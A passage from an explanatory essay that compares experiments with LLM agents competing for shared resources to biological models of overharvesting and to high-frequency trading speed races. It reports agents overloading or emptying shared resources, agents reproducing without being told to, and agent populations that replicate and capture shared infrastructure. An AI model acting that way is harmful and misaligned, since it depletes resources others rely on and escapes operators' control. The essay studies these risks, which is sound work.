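The simplest version has no forecasts, and each of the seven agents tries to use the resource with a probability equal to capacity divided by seven. The calculated overload rate is 26% of rounds when there is room for one agent and 36% when there is room for five. The most sophisticated version overloaded the system in 91.5% of rounds when there was room for one agent, but almost never when there was room for more than about 60% of them. The two versions had equal overload rates when there was room for about half the agents.

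This happens because the agents usually sorted themselves into two opposing groups of three and one loner. Three agents acting together overload a resource with room for one or two, while a group of three plus the loner fits into a capacity of four. However, the comparison makes the simplest version look better than it is, because its designer has to know the capacity and the number of rivals to set the right probability.

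Agents that followed their forecasts won most often when the system failed most often, including 84% of rounds at a capacity of one. Their forecasts mostly led them to stay away, and the rules award the win to agents that hold back when the resource is overloaded. An agent can therefore score very well while the system fails, but these agents did not profit from overuse. The resource was not depleted either, because its full capacity was available again in each round.

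Larger models may not solve the problem. Johnson cites a follow-up by Mori and colleagues in which GPT-4-turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worse than the small models in the same game.

### When users copy successful agents

None of these experiments lets successful strategies for using the resource spread by copying. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. They asked three models to write strategies for several games, with instructions to be either selfish or concerned for the group. In one game, n players share a stock. A restrained player takes 1/(2n) of it per round, and a greedy player takes twice as much. If all players are restrained, half the stock remains and grows back, but if all are greedy in the same round, the stock is gone for the rest of the game.

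The researchers then simulated 512 users, each with one of the models and one of the two attitudes. After each set of games, every user compared its results with those of another user chosen at random. The larger the other user's advantage, the more likely the first was to copy its model and attitude. Rare random changes added variation. Each of the 100 runs lasted 2,000 generations.

In groups of four, 56% of users ended up with the group-minded attitude, and welfare was 91% of the way from the worst possible result to the best. In groups of 64, only 19% had that attitude, and welfare was 15% of the way. This decline with group size is in the same direction as Frank's result that n unrelated competitors keep only 1/n of their potential output. Willis and colleagues suggest that small groups sometimes consist entirely of group-minded users by chance and earn enough that others copy them.

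This experiment has inheritance, selection and a stock that can run out. But every new game starts with a full stock, and there are always 512 users. Overuse lowers users' scores, but it doesn't remove any users or leave less for the next generation, so the design rules out evolutionary suicide. The strategies also don't evolve in small steps, because a user who copies an attitude receives a random strategy from a fixed collection.

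In other simulations, the population size can change. The agents in *Why Are We Moral?* (2025) have different moral types, can reproduce once they have 12 health points, and die of old age if they survive long enough. The researchers created scarcity themselves by halving the supply of resources. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) reports that agents in a world with abundant resources reproduced without being told to, and their numbers grew exponentially over 200 steps.

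No published experiment with LLM agents appears to have tracked a heritable harvesting trait as it spread, depleted a lasting stock and shrank the population. Simulations with much simpler programmed agents suggest what such an experiment might find. In *Cultural multilevel selection of institutions for sustainable social metabolism* (2026), agents that overharvested a local resource died out, and restrained agents later spread into the recovering areas. When all agents shared one global resource, the whole population died out in every run. Keeping the consequences of overharvesting local protected restraint, just as local migration did among the phages described earlier.

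### Biological models in terms of AI agents

The biological models can be extended to AI agents, but the extension here is an inference that no experiment has tested as a whole. The example is a service that many companies' agents use and that slows down under heavy load.

| Part of the model | Among animals, plants or microbes | Among AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Trait | Harvesting intensity or height | Number of requests an agent sends |
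| Resource | Prey or sunlight | The service's capacity |
| Cost | Food spent on competing instead of reproducing | Computing time and money spent on extra requests |
| Threshold | Density below which the prey die out | Load at which the service fails or its owner closes it |
| Copying rule | Better competitors leave more offspring | Operators reuse the model, prompt or code of agents that finish more tasks |

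Willis and colleagues mention that AI crawlers competing to collect training data have already overloaded small code-hosting sites and knocked them offline. Nobody has shown that the more aggressive crawlers became common because companies copied them, which would have to be true for this to count as selection.

Whether escalation stops depends largely on how operators choose which agents to copy. If they copy only agents that earn more than they spend, escalation can stop once extra requests cost more than they bring in. If they always copy the best-performing fifth, selection continues however poor the results become, because there is always a best fifth. Invasion fitness likewise doesn't measure how well the population as a whole is doing.

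Four copies of one AI model emptied the shared battery, even though copies are as closely related as possible and, in Frank's model, such relatedness favours complete restraint. Relatedness restrains competitors only through selection, and there is no selection within a single run, so identical agents are only as restrained as their training and instructions make them. Selection among many such groups could favour restraint, but only if operators copied agents from the groups that had done well together.

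AI agents may also cross the threshold more easily than many living populations do, because software can keep sending the same number of requests even as a resource dwindles. The pathogens in Boldin and Kisdi's models are similar in that they make the same number of contacts however rare their hosts become.

### Stopping the copies and paying for the losers

Unlike natural selection, developers can stop copying a harmful version or go back to an earlier one. They can also change every copy at once. Small mutations could not carry Matsuda and Abrams's timid prey across the gap to a safer level of foraging, but a software update can cross such a gap. An update can also take every agent across a dangerous boundary in a single day.

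This control works only where somebody has authority over all the competitors. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes systems that one organisation governs, systems whose members have agreed on common rules, and open environments with no central authority. Where one organisation governs the system, an operator that notices the damage can recall its agents. In an open environment, a company that withdraws its greedy agents leaves more of the resource for its rivals, which puts it in the position of Hardin's herdsmen. The paper's list of concerning failures includes agent populations that replicate and capture shared infrastructure.

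Another difference from animals is that an AI agent can keep running after it exhausts a shared resource, for as long as someone pays for it. An animal that exhausts its food starves, and its death gives the food a chance to recover. In the battery experiment, the grid played a similar role to outside money on a small scale, covering whatever the reserve could not supply. The agents carried on through all 24 rounds, and reserves that had run empty did not recover.

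Outside funding prevents a scarce resource from recovering when it keeps enough agents running to remove the resource faster than it grows. Suppose the resource grows at a rate of 0.5 per month and each agent removes it at a rate of 0.06. Ten agents remove it at a rate of 0.6, so it declines towards zero. If the agents had to fund themselves from their harvest, some would soon shut down. With eight left, the removal rate would fall to 0.48 and the resource would recover. If investors keep all ten running, it never recovers. The fixed number of predators in Matsuda and Abrams's model has the same effect on timid prey.

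Funding therefore makes the agents' own extinction less likely and the loss of the resource more likely. Funding could instead pay for restraint, as Rehm's treasury did when it fed a fifth member that the lake could not support. Investors may also withdraw when returns fall, but this could happen after the resource has passed its threshold.

### The speed race in financial trading

Economists have measured automated rivalry in detail on stock exchanges. When news changes the value of a share, trading firms race to trade at the old price before others can take or cancel the outdated offers. In *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (2022), Matteo Aquilina, Eric Budish and Peter O'Neill studied messages sent to the London Stock Exchange. The messages include failed attempts, so the researchers could see who lost each race as well as who won.

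A typical share in the FTSE 100 index had about one race per minute. Races most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second, and they made up about 20% of trading volume. An average race was worth only about half a tick, the smallest step by which a price can move. Even so, the economists estimated that about $5 billion a year was at stake in the world's stock markets. The races added roughly £5 to the cost of a £100,000 trade.

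Speed in these races is valuable only relative to other firms. Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim showed this in 2015 for two investments that both follow the American S&P 500 index. When their prices briefly moved apart, the gap lasted a median of 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011. The profit from a typical gap hardly changed, so firms were racing faster for about the same prize, as in Frank's model and Tullock's contests.

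The race resembles natural selection in that faster systems displace slower ones, and the next systems must be faster still to compete. Six firms accounted for more than 80% of wins and losses, which could be because slower competitors dropped out or because entry costs are high. But firms built faster systems deliberately, and the measurements do not show whether successful trading programs were copied more than others. The evidence for a wasteful contest is therefore much stronger than the evidence for natural selection.

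Investors paid more to trade, but the shared resource, the market, did not collapse, so in the terms of Rankin and colleagues this is at most a component tragedy. Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed to weaken the contest by having exchanges collect orders over a short interval and process them together in an auction. An advantage of a few millionths of a second would then rarely decide who wins.
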